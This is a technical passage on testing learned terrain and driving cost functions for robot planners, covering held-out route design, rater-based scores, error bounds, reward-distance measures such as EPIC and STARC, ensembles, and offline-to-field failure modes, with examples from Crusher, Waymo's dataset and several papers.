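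The comparison with hand-made costs used a test site of about 60 km². Engineers had already made a costmap of the site for Crusher's operations by training a classifier on satellite images and choosing a cost for each terrain class. A member of the Crusher team who was not directly involved in the overhead costing supplied the test routes. The learned map's average loss on these routes was 23% lower than the engineered map's.

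A smaller experiment, on a 2 km² site, helps explain where such an improvement comes from. It included a third map, for which LEARCH could use only the classifier's output.

| Source of the costs | Input | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Terrain classes | 0.56 |
| LEARCH | Terrain classes | 0.52 |
| LEARCH | Full set of features | 0.43 |

With the same five-dimensional input, automatic tuning lowered the loss by 0.04. Replacing the classes with the full features lowered it by another 0.09. So about two thirds of the improvement came from information that the classifier had discarded and that an engineer would have struggled to use by hand.

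The engineered map in this smaller test took one hour to make, 40 minutes for the classifier and 20 for the costs. More tuning might have narrowed the gap. This objection applies less to the larger comparison, because it used an engineered map that the team had made for real operations.

Silver and colleagues give neither the number of test routes in these two comparisons nor the spread of the losses between routes, so readers cannot tell how much of the 0.13 gap or the 23% gap could be due to chance. The person who supplied the routes for the larger site was independent of the costing work but belonged to the team, and may have shared its ideas of good driving. Both comparisons use satellite maps, so they do not test the costs that Crusher computed from its own sensors.

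Silver and colleagues replayed logged drives, mainly to compare versions of the learning method. Balanced weighting, which stops costs drifting towards zero, gave a lower loss than unbalanced weighting. A narrow corridor around the training routes also gave a lower loss than no corridor, but the advantage disappeared as the corridor grew. Corridor width had a larger effect on overhead maps, where the loss was between roughly 0.42 and 0.60 for corridors of up to 15 cells.

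They also varied the number of regression trees, which are simple non-linear functions whose outputs LEARCH can add as new features. The first few trees lowered the loss on held-out drives and later ones raised it again, all within a range of about 0.04. Each extra tree lets the cost function fit the training drives more closely, so the training loss could not have been used to decide when to stop adding trees.

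The loss stayed above 0.55 in all these replays, but part of it is unavoidable because drivers change their plans along the way and Crusher's local planner often had no manoeuvre that matched the driver's. The loss is therefore more useful for comparing two versions on the same drives than for judging either one on its own.

### What makes the test fair

Silver and colleagues point out that held-out routes can be used to choose the corridor width, the type of regressor and its complexity. They also used such routes to set the path-length penalty in the heuristic that matched Crusher's local manoeuvres to the expert's drive. This saves tuning by hand, but routes used to choose a setting can no longer give an unbiased estimate of how well it works.

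Suppose engineers compare 20 equally good settings, and chance shifts each measured loss independently with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest measured loss will on average be almost 0.04 below the true loss, which is twice the effect of corridor width on Crusher's logs. In practice the bias is smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same routes and so share some of their error, but it still grows with every new comparison.

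The usual remedy is to divide the demonstrations into three sets: one for training, one for choosing settings, and one held back for a final test. Large driving datasets enforce this split. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 4,021 road-driving clips, each 20 seconds long, from the robotaxi company Waymo, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The dataset is meant for systems that go directly from camera images to a planned trajectory, but its way of testing would suit any planner. Outside teams see only the first 12 seconds of each test clip. Waymo also limits them to six submissions every 30 days, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test set by trial and error.

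Engineers should assign each drive as a whole to either the training set or the test set. If they assign individual time steps at random, one moment from a drive can end up in the training set and the next moment, with the same bushes in view, in the test set. A cost function that has overfit to those bushes can then still score well.

Even this isn't enough if the robot is to work in new places, because two drives in the same wood share its trees and soil. The test then needs sites that contributed nothing to training. Viswanath and colleagues found that even the best hand-set weights changed from site to site. To test performance in new places, Xu and colleagues included several cities only in the test set.

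Seasons and drivers should also be held out. A cost function trained on summer drives has had no examples of bare branches or snow. One trained on a single operator may have learned that person's habits, and only a test on another person's routes can show this. Morales and Ferreri checked for this by leaving pairs of wheelchair drivers out of the fitting. Crusher's drives covered several places, kinds of weather and operators, so they could have supported all these tests, but the published losses are not broken down by these categories.

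When there are too few sites to set one aside permanently, engineers can use a form of cross-validation in which they train on all sites but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on each site once. Silver and colleagues count this among the advantages of automatic learning, because hand-tuning would require an engineer to start over for each site and forget what they had learned from the others.

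The number of time steps also exaggerates the amount of evidence. If a robot misjudges a certain kind of bush, it will do so at every step for as long as the bush is in view. A standard correction divides the number of steps, n, by a factor that depends on how strongly the errors within a drive go together:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

m is the number of steps per drive, and ρ is the correlation between the errors at any two steps of the same drive. Ten drives of 1,000 steps each give 10,000 steps, which carry as much information as 20 independent cases if ρ is 0.5 and about 100 if ρ is 0.1. Recording the same ten drives at twice the rate would add almost no information.

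One way around this is to choose a single moment from each drive. In Waymo's dataset, people watch the whole clip and mark the earliest frame in which the critical event is visible and the vehicle has begun to respond. This also removes the long stretches where any cost function would be good enough.

Those stretches can make a test much too easy. Xu and colleagues note that on nuScenes, an older driving dataset, extrapolating the vehicle's past motion gives strong results without camera images. The off-road equivalent is a costmap with the same cost everywhere, which sends the robot straight towards its goal. If this map's loss is almost as low as the learned map's, the test routes contain too few choices to show what the robot has learned.

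### When both routes are right

Silver and colleagues give the example of an expert who turns left around a large obstacle when turning right would have been slightly shorter. A planner that turns right may have a high validation loss even though it has not made a mistake. Crusher's losses compare each plan with a single route, so they include harmless differences as well as real errors.

Waymo's dataset deals with this by having people judge several trajectories for the same moment. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories, and software sorts them by type of manoeuvre and picks a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. Trained raters choose three of these, at least one of which must be good driving. Each starts with 10 points. The raters deduct 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and can deduct more when faults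 combine. The best of the three always scores at least 6.

The Rater Feedback Score then compares a system's planned trajectory with all three. Around each rated trajectory is a zone of tolerance. At ordinary road speeds, it extends 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthways after 3 seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m after 5 seconds. For slow vehicles, the zone shrinks to as little as half that size. A plan inside the zone gets the full rating s. Outside it, the score falls to

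$$s\times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

where d is the distance from the rated trajectory divided by the tolerance, taking the worse of the two directions. The plan keeps its best result from the three trajectories, averaged over the two times, and never gets less than 4.

If a fallen branch lies in the road, raters might give 10 to passing it on the left, 8 to passing it on the right and 5 to an abrupt stop. The recorded driver went left. A system that plans to pass on the right gets 8, although its path may be metres away from the driver's. If its planned position at 3 seconds is 1.2 m to the side of the rated path, its score for that moment drops to about 5. A plan to drive straight into the branch gets 4.

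Across 19 systems, scores were only mildly related to average distance from the single top-rated trajectory. Which system looks best can therefore depend on whether a test accepts more than one good trajectory.

That doesn't show that the new score is the better measure of driving. To support the new score, Xu and colleagues changed one model in three steps, training it on rare events, then giving it more cameras, then letting it sample several answers. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22, 7.30 and 7.39. This result supports the score only if each change makes a model drive better, and they did not check the ranking against real driving.

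The score also doesn't distinguish a plan that would cause a crash from a safe plan that resembles none of the three rated trajectories, because both get the minimum of 4. An average of 7.7 could come from many slightly imperfect plans or from a mixture of excellent and disastrous ones, so finding the rate of serious errors requires looking at the individual cases.

NAVSIM, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues discuss, scores a planned trajectory without comparing it to a human route. It runs the trajectory in a simulator where other road users do not react, and rates it by measures such as collisions, progress and comfort. Xu and colleagues object that such measures require the positions of everything the vehicle might hit, which are difficult to obtain for a flock of birds, and that they penalise a car for leaving the road even when it does so to avoid an accident. Someone also still has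 to decide how to weigh progress against comfort.

For a vehicle like Crusher, rating several routes would be slower than on a road, because the choices can extend over hundreds of metres. But raters could start with the cases where the planner and the driver choose different routes, rather than assessing every time step. In each case, they could mark the planner's route as equally good, slightly worse or a serious error.

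### How many cases are enough

Suppose raters review 300 independent cases in this way and find no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% when p is 1%. A robot with a rate of 1% or more would therefore pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

If none of n test cases contains a serious error, the 95% upper confidence limit on the serious error rate is about 3/n. Thirty such cases give a limit of about 10%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. One serious error in 300 cases raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%, and the engineers would need about 470 cases in total, with no further serious errors, to bring it back to 1%.

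Few collections of demonstrations are that large. The training drives for Crusher's onboard cost function totaled about 3 km. Waypoints on Crusher's field courses were 200 to 1,000 m apart, so a held-out set of the same length would contain at most 15 legs between waypoints. If each leg counts as one independent case, 15 clean legs would show only that the rate is below about 18%.

Even a 1% rate of serious errors is high for a robot that makes many decisions. A 20 km course with waypoints every 200 m has 100 legs. If the robot has a 1% chance of a serious error on each leg, it has a 63% chance of making at least one before it finishes.

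These limits apply only to cases like those in the sample. Xu and colleagues tested their method for finding rare and difficult events on almost 6.4 million miles of recent driving logs. Software selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or about 0.03% of the total. If the same share held for individual cases, a random sample of 300 would have a 9% chance of containing at least one such event, so a robot that failed at every such event could still be likely to pass.

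Collecting difficult cases on purpose solves that problem, but the results then measure performance only on difficult cases. If a system made no serious error in all 1,505 of Waymo's test clips, and the clips were independent, its error rate on events of that kind would be below about 0.2%. To estimate the rate for everyday driving, engineers would also need to test a sample of ordinary cases and weight the two results by how often each kind occurs. Those proportions differ between places and seasons, so engineers can't take them from summer drives through one forest and apply them to winter in a desert.

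## Testing the learned costs directly

A held-out route can test a cost only if that cost affects the choice of path. In the grass-and-bush example, grass has a cost of 1, and the planner takes the expert's detour whether bush has a cost of 4 or 40. Both cost functions therefore get a validation loss of 0 and a cost ratio of 1.

Suppose that a single cell of bush fills a gap in a hedge. The path through the gap crosses that cell and 5 cells of grass, and the only way round crosses 16 cells of grass, at a cost of 16. If bush costs 4, the path through the gap costs 9 and the robot takes it. If bush costs 40, that path costs 45 and the robot goes round. A thousand held-out routes like the first one would not have revealed this difference, because none of them contains a choice that depends on whether bush costs more or less than 11.

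*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example. A user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the robot learns to prefer A to C and C to B. The robot goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least.

### Changes that leave the best path alone

Some differences between cost functions have no effect on any map. Multiplying every cost by the same positive number is one. Another is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to every place and adds the difference in Φ to the cost of each move. With both changes, the cost of moving from x to y becomes

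$$C'(x\to y)=\lambda\,C(x\to y)+\Phi(y)-\Phi(x),\qquad \lambda>0$$

Along a path, the Φ terms cancel except at the ends, so the total cost is λC(P) + Φ(goal) − Φ(start). Suppose the cost function adds 5 for every metre the robot climbs and subtracts 5 for every metre it descends. All routes between the same two points have the same net climb, so their order does not change. But if the engineers remove the subtraction because their planner cannot handle negative costs, the cost of hilly routes rises relative to flat ones and the best path may change.

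*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) adds another harmless change, which is to redistribute cost among an action's possible results while keeping the expected cost the same. If a robot skids on one attempt in ten, a cost of 10 per skid has the same expected value as a cost of 1 per attempt. The paper cites a proof that two functions rank all ways of behaving in a given environment identically only if they differ by scaling, potential shaping and this kind of redistribution. The redistribution stops being harmless if the skid rate changes, for example after rain.

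Other changes can look harmless on a costmap but alter the robot's route. Adding 10 to the cost of every cell raises the 12-cell detour from 12 to 132 but the 8-cell shortcut only from 14 to 94, so the robot now drives through the bushes. Squaring every cost keeps all terrain in the same order, but if a bush cell costs 2, squaring raises it to 4 and the robot switches from the shortcut to the detour. An engineer who checks only that bushes cost more than grass would miss both changes.

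### What the demonstrations leave open

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, stress that the ambiguity remains even with unlimited demonstrations in one environment. They call all the functions that fit the expert's behaviour the "feasible set" and distinguish three ways to act on it. A program can pick any member, choose the behaviour with the best worst-case performance across the set, or average over the members.

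Suppose the engineers know from the demonstration that bush costs more than 3, and assume it costs no more than 40. At the hedge, a program that picks any value in that range may go either way. Going round wastes at most 8, if bush really costs 3, while driving through wastes up to 29, if it costs 40. A worst-case method therefore goes round. So does a method that averages all the values with equal weight, because the average is 21.5. But if the engineers had assumed an upper limit of 10, every method would drive through. The decision therefore depends on a limit that the engineers assumed rather than learned from the demonstration. Lazzati and Metelli find a related problem in a common choice of weights, which treats all rewards in a fixed range as equally likely (a reward is a cost with the sign reversed). These weights make some behaviours more likely than others before any demonstration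 is given. They propose weights that avoid this, but no weights can recover information that is missing from the demonstration.

A better remedy is to collect demonstrations that distinguish between the candidate cost functions. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let a program choose the environment for each new demonstration based on how much it should reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. With 100 small mazes available, one version of the method performed as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. It often chose mazes with no reachable goal, because the expert's aimless wandering there showed that the other cells were equally good.

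These results come from simulated experts on 49-cell grids, with rewards that are weighted sums of known features. An off-road team can't rearrange a forest, but it can place waypoints on either side of a hedge and see which route the expert takes.

### Ranking pairs of routes

Engineers can also show someone two routes, ask which is better, and check whether the learned cost function gives the preferred route a lower total cost. This test requires neither driving the routes nor running a planner. A stated preference is also easier to interpret than a demonstration, which may reflect a driver's poor planning rather than the driver's goals.

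In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) applied this check to published reward functions for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 publications and examined 10 in detail, mostly with help from the researchers who had written them. Nine of the 10 gave enough information to score two imagined trips, one in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the trip with the crash a higher score.

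People designed these functions by hand, so the result is not evidence about learned costs, but the same check works on a learned function after training. One wrong ranking proves that the function has a flaw. It does not measure how serious the flaw is, although a strong human preference for the trip the function ranked lower suggests that the flaw matters. Failures are a good source of pairs to compare. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with some unwanted behaviour, changing it just enough to remove that behaviour, and checking which version scores better.

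The choice of pairs matters more than their number. A single question about the hedge can distinguish a bush cost of 4 from one of 40, while asking about the original detour and shortcut cannot. The test needs only human judgement as a reference, which a robot team can get by showing its own operators recorded maps and photographs. The pairs should come from places where an engineer has checked the features, because if perception labels a bush as grass, the ranking can be wrong even when the costs are correct.

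### The risk a function accepts

Two of the nine driving functions ranked the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues then tested how much risk of a crash each function would accept for the chance of a successful trip. If G is the total reward of a trip, the function is indifferent between staying parked and driving when the probability p of success satisfies

$$G_{\text{parked}}=p\,G_{\text{success}}+(1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

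Suppose a function gives 10 for a successful 1 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −40 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. Then p is 0.8, so the function favours driving as long as fewer than one trip in five ends in a crash. To make this easier to judge, Knox and colleagues convert it to distance per collision:

$$\text{km per collision}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+0.5\right)\times\text{length of a successful trip}$$

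There are four successful trips for each crash, and the crash happens after half a kilometre, so the function would rate a car that crashes every 4.5 km as acceptable.

Nine published functions were compared with crash-rate estimates for human drivers, including a rough one for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest function, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the estimate for the drunk teenager. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that the other eight are too lenient.

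Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a car still learning to drive may respond to a heavy collision penalty by never moving. They answer that engineers can start with a car that already drives competently or raise the penalty gradually during training. The objection is weaker for a robot like Crusher, because its planner must find a path to the goal and cannot choose to stay still.

Engineers can work out how heavily a terrain cost function penalises a crash, even though it has no explicit reward for one. With a bush cost of 4, the robot will drive up to 3 extra cells of grass to avoid one cell of bush. Suppose that one bush cell in 1,000 traps the vehicle, that this is the only reason to avoid bush, and that cells are half a metre wide. Trapping the vehicle is then as bad, under this function, as driving 3,000 extra cells, or 1.5 km. With a bush cost of 40, the figure is 19.5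 km. An operator who could not choose between 4 and 40 may well be able to say whether avoiding a rescue is worth 1.5 km or 19.5 km of extra driving.

The operator can say what trade-off is acceptable, but the rate of getting trapped is harder to measure. By the 3/n rule, showing that this rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent crossings with no vehicle trapped. Most teams could run enough crossings only on common terrain, or to rule out a much higher rate.

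### A short exam

Ranking tests raise the question of how many pairs are enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the smallest set of questions that certifies agreement between a robot and a person. They count a robot as aligned within ε if, from every starting state, its behaviour scores at most ε below the best possible under the person's reward function.

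In the simplest version, the person's reward is a known weighted sum of features. Each comparison between a better and a worse option then limits the weights that the robot may have. If Δ is a table whose rows contain the differences in feature counts, and w′ is the list of the robot's reward weights, the robot passes when

$$\Delta w' > 0$$

in every row. Many rows are redundant. The expert's preference for the 12-cell detour over the shortcut, and for the shortcut over the 15-cell detour, already limits the cost of bush to between 3 and 4.5. Asking whether the shortcut also beats 20 cells of grass would add nothing, since that only requires bush to cost less than 7. The exam therefore needs two questions, and a robot with a bush cost of 40 fails the second. A pass guarantees agreement only on maps where no choice turns on a value between 3 and 4.5.

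The proof relies on the strong assumptions that the robot always chooses what its own reward function rates highest and that the robot and the person use the same features. The basic guarantee covers only the environment the tester built the exam for. If the tester can only watch the robot's actions, no finite number of observations can prove exact agreement, because a robot that acts at random might happen to choose correctly every time.

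Brown and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulator without assuming that the person could write down the reward. They used a program to collect preferences between trajectories and turn them into an exam. With a simulated person, the best exams correctly classified every test function as aligned or misaligned, and one of them needed only 6 of the 100 questions. In a pilot study with real people's preferences, accuracy was 72%. At that accuracy, an exam is useful for finding bad cost functions but can't certify good ones.

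This exam also uses human judgement as its reference, so a robot team could run one like it. The formal guarantee is harder to get because the proof requires the cost of a path to be a weighted sum of features. LEARCH takes the exponential of a sum of features, so its path costs don't have that form. Brown and colleagues point out that the features can be complex, even the last layer of a neural network, but the person and the robot still have to share them. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation on teaching robots how people want them to drive, reviews both this exam and the checks by Knox and colleagues but leaves new verification methods outside its scope.

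### Measuring the distance between two functions

If engineers had the true cost function, they could compare the learned one with it directly. Simply subtracting one from the other would count harmless differences as errors. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores scaling and potential shaping. It first standardises each reward function R:

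$$\tilde R(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')-M(s)+\gamma\left(M(s')-\overline{M}\right)$$

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ a discount that gives later rewards less weight. M(s) is the average reward for taking a random action in state s and landing in a random next state, and M̄ is the average of M over random states. Potential shaping changes these averages as well as R, and in the formula the changes cancel. The distance is then

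$$D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_1,R_2)=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho(\tilde R_1,\tilde R_2)}{2}}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised functions over a sample of moves. Equivalent functions have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exact opposites 1.

In an experiment by Gleave and colleagues, a simulated point had to get round a wall to a goal. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Two rewards learned from demonstrations were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true one, measured on a sample of random movement. The policies trained alongside them scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as the policy trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the same two learned rewards scored only −27 and −31. The distances revealed a problem that would have been missed by judging the rewards on the behaviour seen during training.

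The result depends on which moves are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except at a false goal behind the wall, where it was higher than at the real goal. With a sample of an expert's movements, which never went near the false goal, the distance between the two rewards was almost zero. With a mixture of expert and random movements, it was 0.40. Demonstrations alone are therefore a poor sample, because the costs that most need checking are on ground the expert avoided.

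EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists this among the changes that preserve the best policy. That is true in the endless, discounted tasks for which Gleave and colleagues proved their results, but not for a robot that stops when it reaches its goal, as adding 10 to every cell showed. If the sample contains only driving moves, EPIC would put the original and raised costs at distance 0, even though one set sends the robot round the bushes and the other sends it through them.

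*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the random states in EPIC's standardising step can form moves outside the training data, where a learned function's values are inaccurate. Its alternative draws the next states from a model of how the environment responds. Skalse and colleagues define a worst-case loss from optimising the wrong function, and show that a small EPIC distance does not limit this loss and a large distance does not guarantee a large loss. Their STARC distances provide both guarantees, but they also require a model of the environment.

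A robot's planner already contains a model of how the vehicle moves, but a team that has to learn the costs has no true cost function to compare them with. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a reference is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing functions learned by different methods or from different data, and giving more credit to a large group of similar ones. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with the true costs, because functions trained on the same drives or features can share the same mistake.

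### Where learned costs disagree

Comparing learned cost functions cell by cell shows where on the map they disagree. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) trained an ensemble of 16 neural networks on about an hour of human driving in an all-terrain vehicle. Each network turned 12 features per cell, all from LiDAR, into a costmap 80 m across. The networks should agree where the demonstrations determine the cost, but they may disagree on ground that the drivers rarely crossed.

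Path-planning software needs one cost per cell. Triest and colleagues obtained it with conditional value-at-risk, the average of the costs beyond a chosen point in the distribution. Suppose 14 networks give a patch of tall grass a cost of 2 and the other two give it 10. The plain average is 3. A setting of 0.9 averages only the highest tenth of the costs, so the patch costs 10 and the robot tries to avoid it. A setting of −0.9 averages only the lowest tenth, so the patch costs 2.

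On about 15 minutes of separate test drives, paths planned with the average of the networks were 44% closer to the human paths than paths from a baseline that treated tall objects as obstacles. Triest and colleagues then tested the vehicle on a 1.6 km course with waypoints 50 m apart. A safety driver took over if it was about to hit an obstacle or had missed a waypoint by more than 4 m.

| Costs used for planning | Interventions | Distance driven autonomously | Average speed |
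|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle baseline | 7 | 1,465 m | 3.21 m/s |
| Ensemble, lowest costs (−0.9) | 4 | 1,482 m | 3.25 m/s |
| Ensemble, average | 3 | 1,498 m | 3.29 m/s |
| Ensemble, highest costs (0.9) | 4 | 1,592 m | 3.14 m/s |

The paper's headline figure of 57% fewer interventions comes from planning on the plain average, which ignores disagreement between the networks. Planning on the highest costs made the vehicle avoid patches of moderately tall grass and drive further, but it needed one more intervention than the average did, a difference that could easily be chance on a single course. The experiment shows that the setting changes how cautiously the vehicle drives, but it doesn't show that caution about disagreement makes the vehicle safer. It also didn't test a single network, so it can't separate the benefit of an ensemble from the benefit of learned costs in general. Triest and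 colleagues leave open how to choose the setting.

An ensemble of weighted sums produced costmaps that hardly changed with the setting. These functions agreed almost everywhere, perhaps because they were too simple to fit the same drives in different ways. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the costs are right. If the LiDAR features miss a rock hidden in tall grass, all 16 networks can give that spot the same low cost.

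The only reference an ensemble needs is the demonstrations the team already has, and its main drawback is the extra computation needed to train and run more networks. Engineers can also use the networks' disagreements to guide the other tests. If half the networks would send the robot through the gap in the hedge and half would send it around the hedge, the engineers can show both routes to an operator and ask which is better.

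## Why offline success may not carry over to driving

A replay always follows the person's route, so the robot's choices never affect what it sees next. In the field, the robot continues from wherever its last decision, delays and steering errors took it.

### Errors that compound

This problem is most severe for programs that copy a driver's actions. Suppose such a program picks a wrong action once in 1,000 steps on the driver's own route. The first mistake takes the vehicle somewhere the driver never went, where the program has no examples to follow. In the worst case, it gets every later step wrong too. If ε is the error rate on the driver's route, the expected number of wrong steps out of T is

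$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t}\right]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^{2}}{2}$$

as long as εT is small. Over 100 steps this comes to about 5, compared with 0.1 if the program could recover at once from each mistake. Over 200 steps it comes to almost 19, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of errors. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the general form of this result in 2010. An offline test measures only ε, because it puts the program back on the driver's route after every step.

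A planner that searches over learned costs can return to its path without having been shown how. If Crusher slid a metre off its path, the planner searched again from the new position in the next cycle. The cells there had costs too, even if nobody had driven across them. One wrong step therefore doesn't make the next one wrong, and errors need not grow with the square of the distance.

But replanning can't undo a slide into a ditch, and after a recoverable mistake it helps only if the costs are still right in the new place. If the robot takes a wrong turn into a ravine, it may have to choose between scree, wet rock and a steep bank. The demonstrators avoided all three, so their routes show that each is worse than the track but not which is the least bad. The robot also senses the ground from angles that no demonstration covered. Costs from satellite maps avoid this problem with angles, since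 the map is the same wherever the robot stands.

### The search for wrongly cheap ground

Suppose 200 routes lead to a goal. One crosses a boulder field and has a true cost of 60, while the others cost between 12 and 50. The learned cost function gives the correct cost for the other 199 routes but gives the boulder route a cost of 10. An engineer who tests it on random pairs of routes will find that it ranks about 99% of them correctly, because it is wrong only on pairs that include the boulder route. The planner, however, compares all 200 routes and picks the one with the lowest learned cost, so it sends the robot over the boulders every time.

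The opposite error, overestimating the cost of a good route, does much less harm. If the function had given the best route a cost of 60, the robot would have taken the second-best route and lost only the difference between the two. A planner that minimises cost therefore tends to choose bad ground whose cost the function has underestimated, and a larger map has more places where such an error can occur.

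LEARCH provides some protection against costs that are too low, because it runs the planner during training and raises the cost of ground that the planner crosses and the expert does not. Replaying held-out drives can expose the same error on new maps. Neither method can reveal ground whose cost is too low if it lies outside the recorded maps or if the sensors could not see it from the expert's route.

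In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how badly a policy can behave when the learned reward it was trained on scores well in tests. They used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 pairs of trajectories, with the better trajectory in each pair labelled according to the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

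| Task | Test pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. In the feeding task, nearly all the training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. A spoon behind the person's head therefore scored better than one in the mouth. The learned rewards rated the failed policies above the successful ones, so poor policy training does not explain the failures.

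Irrelevant inputs were part of the cause. The true reward for reaching depended on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. When Tien and colleagues removed such inputs, the robot did far better, although test accuracy rose only slightly. Across their experiments, validation error predicted performance poorly.

A route planner's path must end at the goal, so it can't earn a good score by spinning on the spot, but the same kind of confusion can still affect it. If the demonstrators always kept to tracks, and the tracks were always lower than the ground beside them, the cost function might learn to assign a low cost to low ground and lead the robot into a stream bed.

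Test scores have the same weakness when engineers train a planner to maximise them. The original score of the NAVSIM benchmark gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 pairs of otherwise similar trajectories. One trajectory in each pair ran against the traffic, for 8.8 m on average, yet the mean scores of the two groups differed by only 0.00002. After training to maximise this score, two versions of the ReCogDrive planner scored higher but kept to the correct direction less often. Another planner, NoRD, improved on both measures, so the omission does not always lead to worse behaviour.

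### Close to the expert but unsafe

Maximum margin planning requires only a small margin over paths that nearly match the demonstration, even if one of them goes straight over a rock that the driver swerved to avoid.

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues, 2026) tested this on road driving. The planner samples 512 trajectories that the car could physically follow, and a network assigns each one a cost. Training requires the cost of every sampled trajectory to exceed the cost of the expert's by some margin. In one version, the margin grows with distance from the expert's trajectory; in another, it depends on whether the sampled trajectory hits something or leaves the road; and a third combines the two.

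Abouelazm and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen unsafe trajectory had a higher cost than a randomly chosen safe one. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. They tested on the nuScenes dataset, which they also used for training, and on 2.6 hours of driving logs from Germany without further training.

| Margin based on | Separation, nuScenes | Collisions, nuScenes | Separation, German logs | Collisions, German logs |
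|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to expert | 0.71 | 0.20% | 0.56 | 1.71% |
| Collisions and road edges | 0.87 | 0.11% | 0.66 | 1.48% |
| Both | 0.86 | 0.07% | 0.63 | 0.68% |

With distance alone, the costs hardly separated safe from unsafe trajectories on the German roads. Adding the safety terms cut collisions by more than half on both datasets, but separation on new roads was still poor. The version with the best separation did not have the fewest collisions. As in the boulder example, a planner uses only the lowest-cost trajectories, so a good ranking of all 512 does not guarantee a safe choice. These results come from offline tests of three-second plans, and none of the versions drove a car.

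*Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (2026) takes a similar approach, searching for trajectories that are close to the expert's but fail a safety check and using them as negative examples in training. Both methods require knowing where the collisions and road edges are. Off the road, someone would have to label the ground that would have damaged or trapped the vehicle, without any demonstrations of driving over it.

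### A different planner, delay or vehicle

Even if the costs are correct, an offline test may not reproduce how the robot moves. If the wheels respond half a second after a sensor reading, a robot travelling at 3.3 m/s covers about 1.6 m in that time, more than three half-metre cells. A replay that starts each plan from the robot's position at the time of the reading ignores this movement. The vehicle may also be unable to follow the planned path. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) gives the example of predicted waypoints that would need more acceleration than the vehicle can produce.

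Zhu and colleagues compared five planners before and after optimisation on 288 difficult simulated scenes, with a new plan every half second. They changed only how the car carried out its plans. Either a steering controller followed each plan with a simple model of a car, or the car moved exactly as planned. With the controller, optimisation raised the scores of all five planners. When the car moved exactly as planned, three of the five got worse. For one of these, Qwen-Drive, optimisation reduced the number of times the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 without it.

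The difference came from repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues held Qwen-Drive's first plan fixed, switching between the two settings changed its score by only 0.005. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83% of the optimised planner's plans included slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car carried out only the first half second of each plan, and the next plan usually raised the speed again. In 196 scenes, every new plan raised the speed that the previous one had predicted for the same moment, so the planned slowdown never happened.

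They explain that the controller may smooth out faults that exact playback exposes, but they did not isolate the cause. Most of these planners output trajectories directly, and none searches a costmap. A robot that plans on a costmap and replans before finishing a manoeuvre could still repeat an error in the same way, for instance if every plan places the swerve after the part the robot carries out.

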